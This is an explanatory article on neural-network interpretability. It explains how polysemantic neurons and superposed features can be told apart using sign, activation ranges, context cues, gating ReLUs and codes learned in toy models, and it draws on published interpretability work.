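# Decoding superposed features in individual neurons using co-active features

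## Why can one neuron's activation leave open which feature caused it?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to infer what a network has detected from how strongly an individual neuron responds. This often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One remedy is to look at what else is active on the same input. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a second unit that responds to wheels is also active, a car is the better guess. This remedy has no settled name, and the evidence on it is scattered across research on how networks pack information into their layers and on which of their internal features tend to occur together.

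### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number for each input to the network. A simple and much-studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" only for units in layers where something, usually an activation function, makes the individual units special. Without it, one could transform the layer's coordinates and undo the change in the next set of weights. The network would then compute the same outputs with entirely different units, so it would make little sense to ask what any one of them responds to.

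A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues considered three stricter ones without committing to any. The arithmetic only requires that each feature have a value, which is zero when the property is absent. Features are sparse when they are zero on most inputs, as the snout feature is for most photographs.

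A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats an example from an earlier paper on an image model, in which one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Any of these three features could have caused a high activation of that neuron. They are its competing features, which an observer must tell apart.

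Superposition is the best-known explanation for such neurons. Suppose each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and some neurons' activations must depend on more than one feature.

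Overlap has a price, which appears when something tries to recover a feature's value from the activations. Any function that does so is a readout, whether it sits in the next layer of the network or in an analyst's software. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, split the output of a linear readout into its parts. If h is the layer's state, w₁, w₂ and so on are the feature directions, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature values, and v is the direction along which the readout measures feature 1, then, leaving aside noise,

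v·h = (v·w₁)f₁ + (v·w₂)f₂ + (v·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the signal, and the others are interference from features active at the same time. If v·w₂ is 0.2 and feature 2 has the value 1, feature 2 adds 0.2 to the readout for feature 1, even when feature 1 is absent. Elhage and colleagues explain that sparsity makes this interference tolerable, because rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter out small errors.

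Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), under which features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single readout can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, but the features of a trained network are unknown. Researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network with many units, called latents, that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations with only a few latents active at a time. A latent may match a feature of the original network, though sparse autoencoders sometimes split one feature across several latents.

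### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

It would be a mistake to infer superposition from every polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample. Let two neurons carry two features, a on the first and b on the second, and rotate this arrangement by 45°. The neurons now carry

n₁ = (a − b)/√2 and n₂ = (a + b)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the original values can be recovered exactly, even when both features are active: a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₂ − n₁)/√2. The mixing comes from the choice of coordinates. However, someone who looks only at n₂ can't tell which feature caused its activation, as with the cat-and-car neuron.

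Training may put only weak pressure on features to line up with individual neurons. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately gives training some reason to align them, but misalignment does harm mainly on inputs where several features occur together, and these inputs are rare when features are sparse. Chance also plays a part. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that a network's random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when the network has room for every feature.

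Some computations also use mixed neurons. To multiply two numbers x and y, a small ReLU network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximate each square with a few neurons. A neuron that helps approximate (x + y)² responds when either x or y is large. This mixing cannot come from having more features than neurons, because only two quantities are involved.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the observer doesn't know the concept that connects its triggers. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would activate more strongly when the gas got warmer or when two different gases mixed. An observer who knew no thermodynamics would think these triggers were unrelated and call the neuron polysemantic.

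How to separate features that share a neuron depends on why they share it. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, one fixed change of coordinates gives each feature its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do that, because there are more features than axes. But when only one neuron's activation is known, the reason for the sharing makes no difference, and what matters is how much information that one number can carry.

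### Two features in one number, told apart by sign

One number can carry more than one feature. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work through, two independent features, a and b, each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them as h = a − b. Feature a is then read as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h).

| a | b | Probability | h = a − b | Readout of a | Readout of b |
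|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is right in the first three rows. In the last row, the features cancel, so h is zero and the readout wrongly marks both as absent.

How much this failure costs depends on how often it happens. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. Here the mean squared error for each feature is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

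R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and about 0.99 when p is 0.01. It approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

A linear readout does much worse. The best one for a returns p + h/2. When the features are rare, that is about one half if a is present and about minus one half if b is. It cannot ignore b, because a straight line that rises when h goes from 0 to 1 must also fall when h goes from 0 to −1. Its R² is exactly 1/2 for every value of p. ReLU is flat on one side of zero, and this flat stretch is what removes the interference. (For common features the order reverses: above p = 1/3 the linear readout scores higher, since the two features then cancel too often.)

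Analysts often test for a feature with a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor probe score does not establish that the feature is absent, because a layer may store it almost perfectly in a form that only a nonlinear readout can use.

This arrangement can also reduce the network's error. If the network stored a exactly and always output 0 for b, its total squared error would be p. Storing both gives an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half. Elhage and colleagues found such opposed pairs in small networks that they trained on sparse features with a ReLU at the output, but never in versions without the ReLU.

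The scheme works only if the stored number can go negative. In these models it can, because h is a hidden dimension with no activation function. A ReLU neuron with the same weights would output max(0, a − b), so an input containing only b would produce 0, the same as an empty input. A second neuron with the opposite weights could detect b, but then each feature would have its own neuron and nothing would be shared. For one ReLU neuron to respond to both cat faces and car fronts, both must increase its activation. The activation's sign then can't distinguish the two features, which leaves only its size.

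### Separate ranges

The size of a neuron's activation arguably cannot show which feature caused it. Suppose the activation rises with the amount of dog head in a picture, and also with the amount of car front. A later layer that receives only this number cannot distinguish the two. Either other features carry the distinction, or the network does not make it, and "dog head or car front" is a single concept for which people have no word. The merged concept would work well enough on training pictures that never require the distinction, but would fail on pictures that do.

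This ambiguity arises when both features raise the activation from the same baseline, and giving each feature its own baseline can nearly remove it. Suppose every input contains exactly one of two quantities, X or Y, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a large constant μ, we can store X as Z = X + μ and Y as Z = Y − μ. The sign of Z then indicates which quantity is present, and we recover its value by subtracting μ if Z is positive or adding μ if Z is negative. The sign is wrong for about one in 740 inputs with μ = 3, and about one in 3.5 million with μ = 5. A ReLU neuron can't output negative numbers, but it could do the same with a low band and a high band, both above zero.

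So one can in principle tell from a single number whether an input contains a dog head or a car front, and how much of it, without using other features. One might still prefer to describe Z as a single unfamiliar concept, but the values of both features can be recovered either way. The construction is less useful as a guide to real networks because it assigns no code to inputs with both features and requires even a faint X to raise the activation by μ. A neuron that responds to each feature in proportion to its value has no such jump, so faint instances of every feature produce similar activations just above zero.

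Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias responds to feature a with weight 1 and to feature b with weight 0.4. If each feature is either on or off, the possible activations are 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4, and each corresponds to exactly one combination of features. This becomes impractical with more features, since ten would need 1,024 distinct activation levels, and a little noise would blur them together. Now suppose the features vary in strength uniformly between 0 and 1, as the active features do in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. Any activation above 0.4 means that a is active, because b can contribute at most 0.4, but a positive activation below 0.4 could come from either feature.

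Feature a is this neuron's primary feature and b is a secondary one. If the two occur equally often and never together, 30 per cent of the inputs that activate the neuron produce activations above 0.4, which only a can cause. For the other 70 per cent, b is the more likely cause by odds of five to two, because all of b's activations fall in this lower range and only some of a's do. Always choosing the more likely feature would be correct 80 per cent of the time. Neurons are often labelled by collecting the inputs that activate them most. For this neuron, that method would find only a, even though b causes half of its activations.

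### Activation ranges in language models

Haider and colleagues tested whether trained language models have something like separate ranges. They used a pretrained Llama-3.2-3B and fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all small or old by today's standards. The texts came from five labelled datasets: film reviews (IMDB and SST2), emotional messages, news stories (AG-News) and encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia-14). The concepts were the class labels, such as "sports" or "business" for a news story. Their "neurons" were the components of each layer's output hidden state rather than ReLU units, so they could be negative, and sign could help separate the concepts.

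Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly each concept activated them, then compared the top 30 per cent for different concepts. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60 per cent of their neurons, compared with about 30 per cent expected for unrelated lists of that length. They read this as a high degree of polysemanticity. Some of the overlap could instead come from neurons that have large activations on almost any text, since these would rank high for both labels.

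Each neuron's activations, plotted separately for each concept, formed curves close to normal distributions. In Llama, between 91 and 99.95 per cent of neurons, depending on the dataset, came within a tolerance of 10 per cent of a normal curve. The curves for different concepts overlapped little in the top-ranked neurons, more in the middle-ranked ones, and most in the lowest-ranked. In GPT-2, the curves overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to become distinct around the fifth or sixth layer.

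The method, NeuronLens, uses these curves to assign each concept a range of activations within τ standard deviations of the concept's mean, where the analyst sets τ. The test erased a concept by interfering with its neurons only when their activations fell within the concept's range. Compared with masking the same neurons altogether, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or 14 on Llama. It left scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same or better in most settings, but slightly reduced accuracy in predicting Wikipedia text.

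That is fair evidence that the size of an activation carries information about the concept. It is less clear how much we can learn from it about competing features. Each text had one label from a short list, so the experiment didn't test what happens when two concepts are both fully present. Some of the labels are also opposites. A neuron that tracked a single scale from hostile to admiring would produce two distinct ranges of activation on film reviews, even if it had no second feature.

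The ranges are also fuzzy. If two concepts have the same spread, their ranges stay separate only when their means differ by more than 2τ standard deviations. If the means are two standard deviations apart and the concepts are equally common, assigning each activation to the nearer mean misclassifies about 16 per cent of them. In the Llama examples, one neuron's typical stories labelled science and technology were about computer chips. Stories with the same label were about subscription plans and mobile phone contracts near the upper edge of the range, and about marathon runners and soldiers' votes near the lower edge.

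### When the values coincide

Haider and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 whose curves for different concepts lay on top of each other. Ranges are useless there, and Bayes' rule shows why. Assume that exactly one of a and b is active, and write z for the neuron's activation. Then

P(a | z) / P(b | z) = [P(a) / P(b)] × [P(z | a) / P(z | b)].

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two features are overall. The second compares how likely each feature is to produce the value z. Sign and range both matter because they change this second ratio. When the two features are equally likely to produce each value, the second ratio is 1 at every z, and the activation gives no information beyond the base rates.

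If a and b have the same weight in the earlier example, the share of correct guesses drops from four in five to one in two. The ambiguity grows if both can be active at once, since an activation of 0.7 may then come from a at 0.7, from b at 0.7, or from a at 0.3 together with b at 0.4. A more powerful readout of the neuron would not help, because these inputs all produce the same activation. If cat faces and car fronts drive their shared neuron over the same values, the information needed to distinguish them has to come from elsewhere in the network.

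## How does a second active feature settle which one is present?

The evidence outside the shared neuron may be a context feature that usually accompanies one of the competing features, as wheels accompany a car front, or other neurons that only one competitor activates. One competitor may also have its own readout elsewhere, which lets us subtract its share of the shared neuron's activation. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named work.

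### Context, code and subtraction

Wheels help because they often appear with car fronts and seldom with cat faces. A context feature like this need not activate the shared neuron, and no weight has to connect the two. In text, the language often provides the context. A neuron that fired on the word "die" would respond to both a German article and an English verb, and a feature for German text would tell them apart. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), an early search for such features in language models, describes individual neurons for French, US patents and the programming language Go. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one of these neurons fired on it only in Go code. Context neurons can also mislead. The French neuron sometimes fired on a French name in text that was not French.

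A feature's code, the set of neurons it activates and their weights, can also help identify it. Suppose cat faces activate neurons 1 and 2, while car fronts activate neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 is ambiguous, but if neuron 2 is active and neuron 3 is inactive, the input contains a cat face. This inference depends on the weights, not on which things tend to occur together, so it would still work for a cat sitting on a wheel. Elhage and colleagues found a very small example in a trained toy network, where two neurons formed a kind of binary code for three features.

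Neuron 2 probably also responds to other features, so a useful code needs more than one spare neuron. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes such a scheme for embedding many small networks, or circuits, in one large network. Each neuron of a small circuit is assigned several neurons in the large network, and neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. To read a small neuron, one averages the large neurons assigned to it.

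If six large neurons encode each small neuron, and one small neuron is active with the value 1, the average over its six large neurons is 1. For an inactive small neuron that shares one of the six, the average is only 1/6. The shared neuron has the same activation in both averages, so the other five distinguish the active small neuron from the inactive one. The 1/6 is interference, and it grows if other active features also use the inactive neuron's large neurons. According to the post, this leakage from active circuits into inactive ones is the leading source of error in the scheme, because it returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer.

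Subtraction is useful when only one of the competitors has a clean readout. If the shared neuron's activation is n = a + b, and another part of the layer gives the value of b, then a = n − b. With n = 0.9 and b = 0.9, a is 0, so that feature is absent. With b = 0.5, a is 0.4. Subtraction therefore works even when both competitors are active, a case that a context feature alone can't resolve. However, it requires knowing how strongly each feature drives the neuron, and any error in the readout of b carries over to a. If the readout is 0.2 too high, the estimate of a will be 0.2 too low.

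Statisticians call the probabilistic form of this reasoning "explaining away". Suppose features a and b occur independently, each on 10 per cent of inputs, and the neuron fires whenever either is present. The neuron then fires on 19 per cent of inputs, and when it fires, the probability of a is 0.10/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If we then learn that b is present, the probability of a drops back to 10 per cent, because b already accounts for the activation. If we instead learn that b is absent, a must be present, provided that nothing else makes the neuron fire.

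### How much a context feature tells us

Unlike subtraction, a context feature rarely gives certainty. To measure what it contributes, assume that exactly one of a and b is present whenever the neuron is active, and let c be the disambiguating feature. Bayes' rule gives

P(a | active, c) / P(b | active, c) = [P(a | active) / P(b | active)] × [P(c | a, active) / P(c | b, active)],

where "active" refers to the neuron. The first bracket holds the odds before we look at c. The second is the likelihood ratio of c, that is, how much more often c accompanies a than b.

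Suppose a and b are equally common, and c is active in 90 per cent of cases where a is present and 10 per cent of cases where b is present. The prior odds are one to one and the likelihood ratio is nine, so observing c raises the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.9. The absence of c is equally informative here, since it lowers the probability of a to 0.1.

We can also express the gain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Write F for which competitor is present and C for whether c is active. The average information that c provides is

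I(F; C | active) = H(F | active) − H(F | C, active),

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. In the example, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so c provides 0.53 bits.

Base rates can undo much of this. If b is nine times as common as a among the inputs that activate the neuron, and c behaves as before, then seeing c makes a and b equally likely. An observer who was 90 per cent sure of b becomes less certain, with uncertainty rising from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. On average c still provides about 0.21 bits, because b is almost certain when c is inactive. But always guessing b is correct 90 per cent of the time, and no rule that also uses c does better.

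A cue can be conclusive but rarely present. If c accompanies a in 30 per cent of cases and never accompanies b, then seeing c shows that a is present. But when a and b are equally common, c is absent from 85 per cent of the relevant inputs, and its absence lowers the probability of a only from 50 to 41 per cent. On average, c provides 0.17 bits of information, about a third of what the fallible 90-and-10 cue provides.

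All of these probabilities are conditional on the neuron being active, so a feature's correlation with a competitor across the whole dataset does not determine whether it is a good cue. Suppose a feature for photographs, as opposed to drawings, is active for 95 per cent of cat faces, 95 per cent of car fronts and half of everything else. It correlates with both competitors across the dataset, but its likelihood ratio is one, so it cannot separate them. Conversely, if c is active on half of all inputs and half of those with a, it has no correlation with a. It is still a good cue if it is active on only 5 per cent of inputs with b, since the likelihood ratio is then ten.

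Evidence from c adds to the evidence from the activation's size. For the neuron with weights 1 and 0.4 for its two features, activations below 0.4 favoured the secondary feature by five to two. If the 90-and-10 cue has the same rates at every activation strength, seeing it changes the odds to 18 to 5 in favour of the primary feature. Further cues multiply the odds in the same way only if they are independent given which competing feature is present. For example, headlights add no further evidence if they are visible exactly when wheels are.

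### A gate in the next layer

So far the observer has been someone with a table of probabilities, but a later layer of the network could also use the cue to decide which competitor is present. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and a neuron already adds its weighted inputs. In the 90-and-10 example, the natural log of the odds in favour of a is 2.2 when c is active and −2.2 when c is inactive, so the neuron would need only a weighted input from c and a bias.

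It is harder to recover the value of a. The readout must equal n when c is 1 and must be 0 when c is 0. A linear readout, αn + βc + γ, changes by the same amount for each unit of n whatever the value of c, so it cannot do both. ReLU can. Let n = a + b, with only one of the two active at a time, values no greater than 1, and c equal to 1 with a and 0 with b. Then use

readout of a = ReLU(n + c − 1)

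readout of b = ReLU(n − c).

When c is 1, the readout of a is ReLU(n), which is n, and the readout of b is ReLU(n − 1), which is 0. When c is 0, the two readouts swap.

The readout of a is a graded version of logical AND. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory of how networks compute with overlapping features on this operation. In the readout of a, n replaces one of the inputs and can have any value from 0 to 1.

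| Input | n | c | Readout of a | Readout of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, cue correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b = 0.7, cue correct | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| a = 0.3, cue half active | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.7, cue half active | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b = 1.4, cue correct | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| b = 0.7, cue wrongly active | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The gate gives the right values in the first two rows. A half-active cue either erases the signal or splits what remains evenly between the two readouts. When one feature is very strong or both competitors are active at once, n can exceed 1, and the excess leaks into the wrong readout. The last row is the most troublesome, since the gate outputs a at full strength when only b is present, and nothing in the output marks this as an error. With the 90-and-10 cue, one activation in ten would go to the wrong feature.

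So the cue has to be reliable on the inputs that activate the neuron. A low error rate over a whole dataset is not enough if the errors fall on those inputs.

The gate must also be large enough to keep the wrong readout at zero. If we replace the 1 with a gate of size g, the readouts become ReLU(n + gc − g) and ReLU(n − gc), so g must be at least the neuron's largest activation. But a much larger gate can distort the correct readout, because it multiplies any error in c. If c is 0.95 when it should be 1, a gate of size 1 reduces a = 0.3 to 0.25, while a gate of size 10 reduces it to zero.

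Finally, the layer must read c without relying on the ambiguous neuron. Suppose the readout of c includes interference of 0.3 times n. An input with b = 1 and no c then produces a false cue of 0.3, and the gate returns 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. If the cue were computed from n alone, it would add no information beyond what n already contains.

Readability requires more than a threshold that separates inputs with a feature from those without it, though analysts often count a feature as present in a layer if some linear readout allows this. Suppose the readout is 0.51 when c is present and 0.49 when it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but with n = 0.8, the gate would return 0.31 for a when c is present and 0.29 when it is absent. The layer could stretch the gap fifty-fold, but it would magnify any noise by the same factor. Hänni and colleagues prove that some features can be separated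 by a threshold even though a further layer of ReLU neurons cannot make their AND separable, because the gap may be arbitrarily small. They therefore use a stronger definition, under which the readout must be within a fixed error ε of the feature's true value on every input.

### A hand-built example

The closest published match to this gate is in *Rotations in Superposition*, a LessWrong post that tests a revised version of the embedding scheme described above. Each small circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector, but only if a separate "On-indicator" α is 1. Writing s for one coordinate of the rotated vector, which lies between −1 and 1, the circuit outputs

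ReLU(s + 2α − 1) − α.

This equals s when α = 1 and 0 when α = 0. The gate is twice as large as the one above because s can be negative. The indicator switches a whole circuit on or off rather than choosing between competing features, but the arithmetic is nearly the same.

The post also covers partly active indicators. A single ReLU that copied the indicator forward as ReLU(2α − 1) would double its error at each layer, so an indicator of 0.9 would become 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2, then 0. The circuits instead use two neurons to compute ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5). This returns 0 when α is at most 0.25 and 1 when α is at least 0.75, so it completely removes errors of up to 0.25, but not larger ones.

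That margin soon proved too small. The test embedded 557 circuits in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, using six network neurons to represent each circuit neuron. With one circuit active, every circuit did better than a trivial baseline for the first two rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat the baseline at the first rotation. As the noise grew, it switched on neurons that should have been silent, and these produced more noise. The post suggests that this cascade begins with the indicators of inactive circuits, which would make the cue the weak point of the gate in this test.

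All of these weights were set by hand, so they show that a network could gate a signal this way, but not whether training produces such gates.

### Decoding by an analyst and use by the network

An analyst can record n and c, apply the formulas above in software and recover a quite accurately. This would show that the layer contains enough information to tell a from b, but the network itself might not use c and might respond to a and b in the same way.

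Shi and colleagues place this difference on a scale of six kinds of claim about a feature. The claim that some readout recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy is near the bottom. The claim that the network uses the feature is near the top, and it requires changing the feature and seeing behaviour change through the proposed pathway. If an analyst decodes the feature successfully, that supports only the weaker claim.

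Hänni and colleagues show that, for any pair of input features, an analyst can construct a linear readout of whether both are active from a wide, untrained layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. The readout adds the activations of neurons that the two features push in the same direction and subtracts those of neurons that they push in opposite directions. These contributions cancel on average when only one feature is active, but when both are active, pushes in the same direction reinforce each other and the readout rises. With enough neurons, this works for every pair at once, as long as few features are active at a time. An analyst who found that "shared neuron active and wheels present" was readable from a trained layer would therefore have learned little about what training had put there.

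Some researchers now include the stronger requirement in their definitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations affect behaviour associated with both. Under this definition, responding to both cat faces and car fronts is not enough to make a neuron polysemantic.

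*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) gives older evidence that a trained language model can come to depend on a context feature. The paper describes a neuron for German text in Pythia 70M, a very small model. Neurons in later layers recognised common German sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and helped to continue them, but only if the German neuron was active. To test this, Quirke and colleagues fixed the German neuron at its average activation on English text. In the fully trained model, this raised the prediction loss on German text by more than 10 per cent. It more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token sequences, although they had picked these sequences because the neuron mattered for them.

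The neuron detected German accurately well before the model relied on it. By checkpoint 13, it separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but disabling it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that detected German well at some point in training, and disabling most of them had no noticeable effect. An analyst might have successfully used any of these neurons to decode an ambiguous activation, but in most cases the result would not have shown how the model reached its predictions.

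Even a large effect does not establish that c works as a gate, because a German neuron could make common German words more likely regardless of other neurons. To separate these possibilities, Quirke and colleagues measured the neuron's direct effect on the output by disabling it while restoring the normal activations of all later components. They also measured its indirect effect, which passes through later layers. Both effects were substantial on German text in general, but the losses on the selected sequences came from the indirect effect, as expected if later neurons depended on the German one.

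To show that a network uses c to tell a from b, one would have to hold the shared neuron's activation fixed while changing only c. With n at 0.3, switching c from 1 to 0 should make later layers respond as if b were present at 0.3 and a were absent. Quirke and colleagues did not run this test on a neuron with known competing features. They speculated that the German requirement might reduce interference by stopping unrelated text from partly activating the later neurons.

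## What codes do small trained networks use?

Toy models are useful for studying codes that tell competing features apart, because the experimenter knows every feature and can inspect every weight. Several of these networks learned codes in which one neuron's activity determines which feature another neuron's activity represents.

### Three features in two neurons

The earliest clear examples come from a model that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 to copy ten features through five ReLU neurons:

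h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x lists the feature values, W holds the weight from each feature to each neuron, and Wᵀ applies the same weights in the opposite direction. Each feature counted three-quarters as much towards the squared error as the one before it, so earlier features were more important. These small networks often trained badly, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest error.

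The code depended on how often the features were active.

| Chance that a feature is active | Code in the best network |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Each neuron serves one feature |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three neurons serve one feature each, and two encode three features |
| 0.15 | Two neurons serve one feature each, and three encode five in no simple pattern |
| 0.12 | One neuron serves one feature, and four encode six |
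| 0.05 to 0.08 | Five neurons encode eight features |
| 0.04 or less | Each feature activates a pair of neurons |

In the code for three features in two neurons, feature A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1) and C produces (1, 1). If we know only that neuron 1 is active, the input may contain A or C. Neuron 2 distinguishes the two because it is inactive for A and active for C.

The trained weights differed slightly from these zeros and ones. Elhage and colleagues describe A and B as pointing in opposite directions, with C perpendicular to both, which fits weights such as (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The ReLU turns each −1 into 0, so a single feature still produces the pattern above. But A and B at equal strength cancel, and both neurons output 0. With weights of zeros and ones, they would instead produce (1, 1), the same as C. The output therefore misses A and B rather than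 falsely showing C. At unequal strengths, such as 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, the activations are (0.6, 0), the same as for A alone at strength 0.6.

The readout of C is also imperfect because it responds to A. With these idealised weights, it adds the two activations, which gives 2 when only C is active and 1 when only A is active. A bias of −1 would remove the false signal from A, but it would also erase C whenever C's value was below one half.

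### A neuron that marks the kind of feature

In the code for six features in four neurons, one neuron seems to indicate whether the active feature is one of the three important features or one of the three unimportant ones. Each important feature activates two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature activates only one.

Call the marker neuron M and the others 1, 2 and 3. Without M, activity in neurons 1 and 2 could come from the important feature that uses this pair or from two unimportant features at once. Suppose M has weight 1 for important features and −1 for unimportant ones, and all other weights are 1 or 0. The readout of the unimportant feature on neuron 1 is then h₁ − M. This is 1 when that feature is active alone and 0 when the important feature on neurons 1 and 2 is active, so M works like the ReLU gate described earlier.

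The marker fails when features of both kinds occur together. If the important feature on neurons 1 and 2 and the unimportant feature on neuron 3 are both active at strength 1, their effects on M cancel, so neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active and M is inactive, just as if all three unimportant features were present.

The eight-feature code extends this scheme. One neuron again separates important from unimportant features, and each feature also activates either one or three of the other four neurons. There are four ways to choose one neuron and four ways to choose three, which gives eight combinations. When features are rarest, no neuron marks importance, and each feature activates a pair of neurons instead. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each of the ten features.

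Pairs are also easy to confuse. The features on neurons {1, 2} and {3, 4} together activate the same four neurons as those on {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or on {1, 4} and {2, 3}. This confusion can arise only when two or more of the ten features are active at once, which happens on only about 6 per cent of inputs if each feature is active on 4 per cent. If each is active on 50 per cent, it happens on 99 per cent of inputs, and the code would be nearly useless.

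Elhage and colleagues point out that this model has a serious weakness, because copying features doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. The ReLU only restricts how the network can store them. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made these positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes on its input unchanged. Networks that need the activation function for their task are a better guide to the codes trained networks use.

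### Asymmetric superposition and inhibition

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model to compute the absolute value of each feature, with feature values between −1 and 1. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, neurons began to respond to several features each when each feature was active on about a tenth of inputs or fewer. When each feature was active on one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

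In one network with only a little superposition, most weights followed the two-neuron recipe. Two pairs of neurons did something else, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition with inhibition. In their example, a shared neuron receives feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −1/2, so

h = ReLU(2a − b/2).

It adds h/2 to the output for a and 2h to the output for b. If a = 1 and b = 0, then h = 2, so the output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. If a = 0 and b = −1, then h = 1/2, so the output for b is correctly 1, but the output for a is 1/4 instead of 0.

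If the input weights were equal in size, at 1 and −1, and the output weights were 1, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights reduce this interference to 1/4 in one direction but raise it to 4 in the other, which is worse overall unless something removes the larger interference.

A second neuron does this by inhibiting the output for b. Suppose it computes ReLU(a) and connects to the output for b with an illustrative weight of −4.

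| Input | Shared neuron | Output for a | Output for b, no inhibition | Output for b, with inhibition | Correct outputs for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 | 1, 1 |

The second neuron disambiguates the shared neuron's activity. When the second neuron is silent, the shared neuron's activity counts as evidence of b. When the second neuron is active, its inhibition subtracts a's share, which leaves the correct value of b in the third row. Stronger inhibition would also work when only a is active, because the output ReLU turns any negative total into 0, but it would reduce or erase b when both features are active.

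The subtraction works less well when b is positive. If a and b are both 1, the shared neuron's activation is 1.5, which adds 3 to the output for b, and the inhibition subtracts 4. Even if another neuron supplies the correct 1 for positive b, the total is 0. This simplified version also saves no neurons, since it uses two to handle only the positive side of a and the negative side of b. The arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron has other uses.

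### Codes read from the signs of the weights

For logical tasks, researchers can sometimes read the codes from the weights without recording activations. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate Boolean formulas, in which every input is true (1) or false (0). A typical formula was true if at least one of its clauses was true, and a clause was true only if all its variables were.

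They call the learned arrangement feature channel coding. The variables in a clause have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which is the clause's code. Each neuron in the code computes roughly ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b), a soft version of AND. The code can be found by listing the neurons that have a positive weight to the output and a positive weight from every variable in the clause. This doesn't require the exact sizes of the weights.

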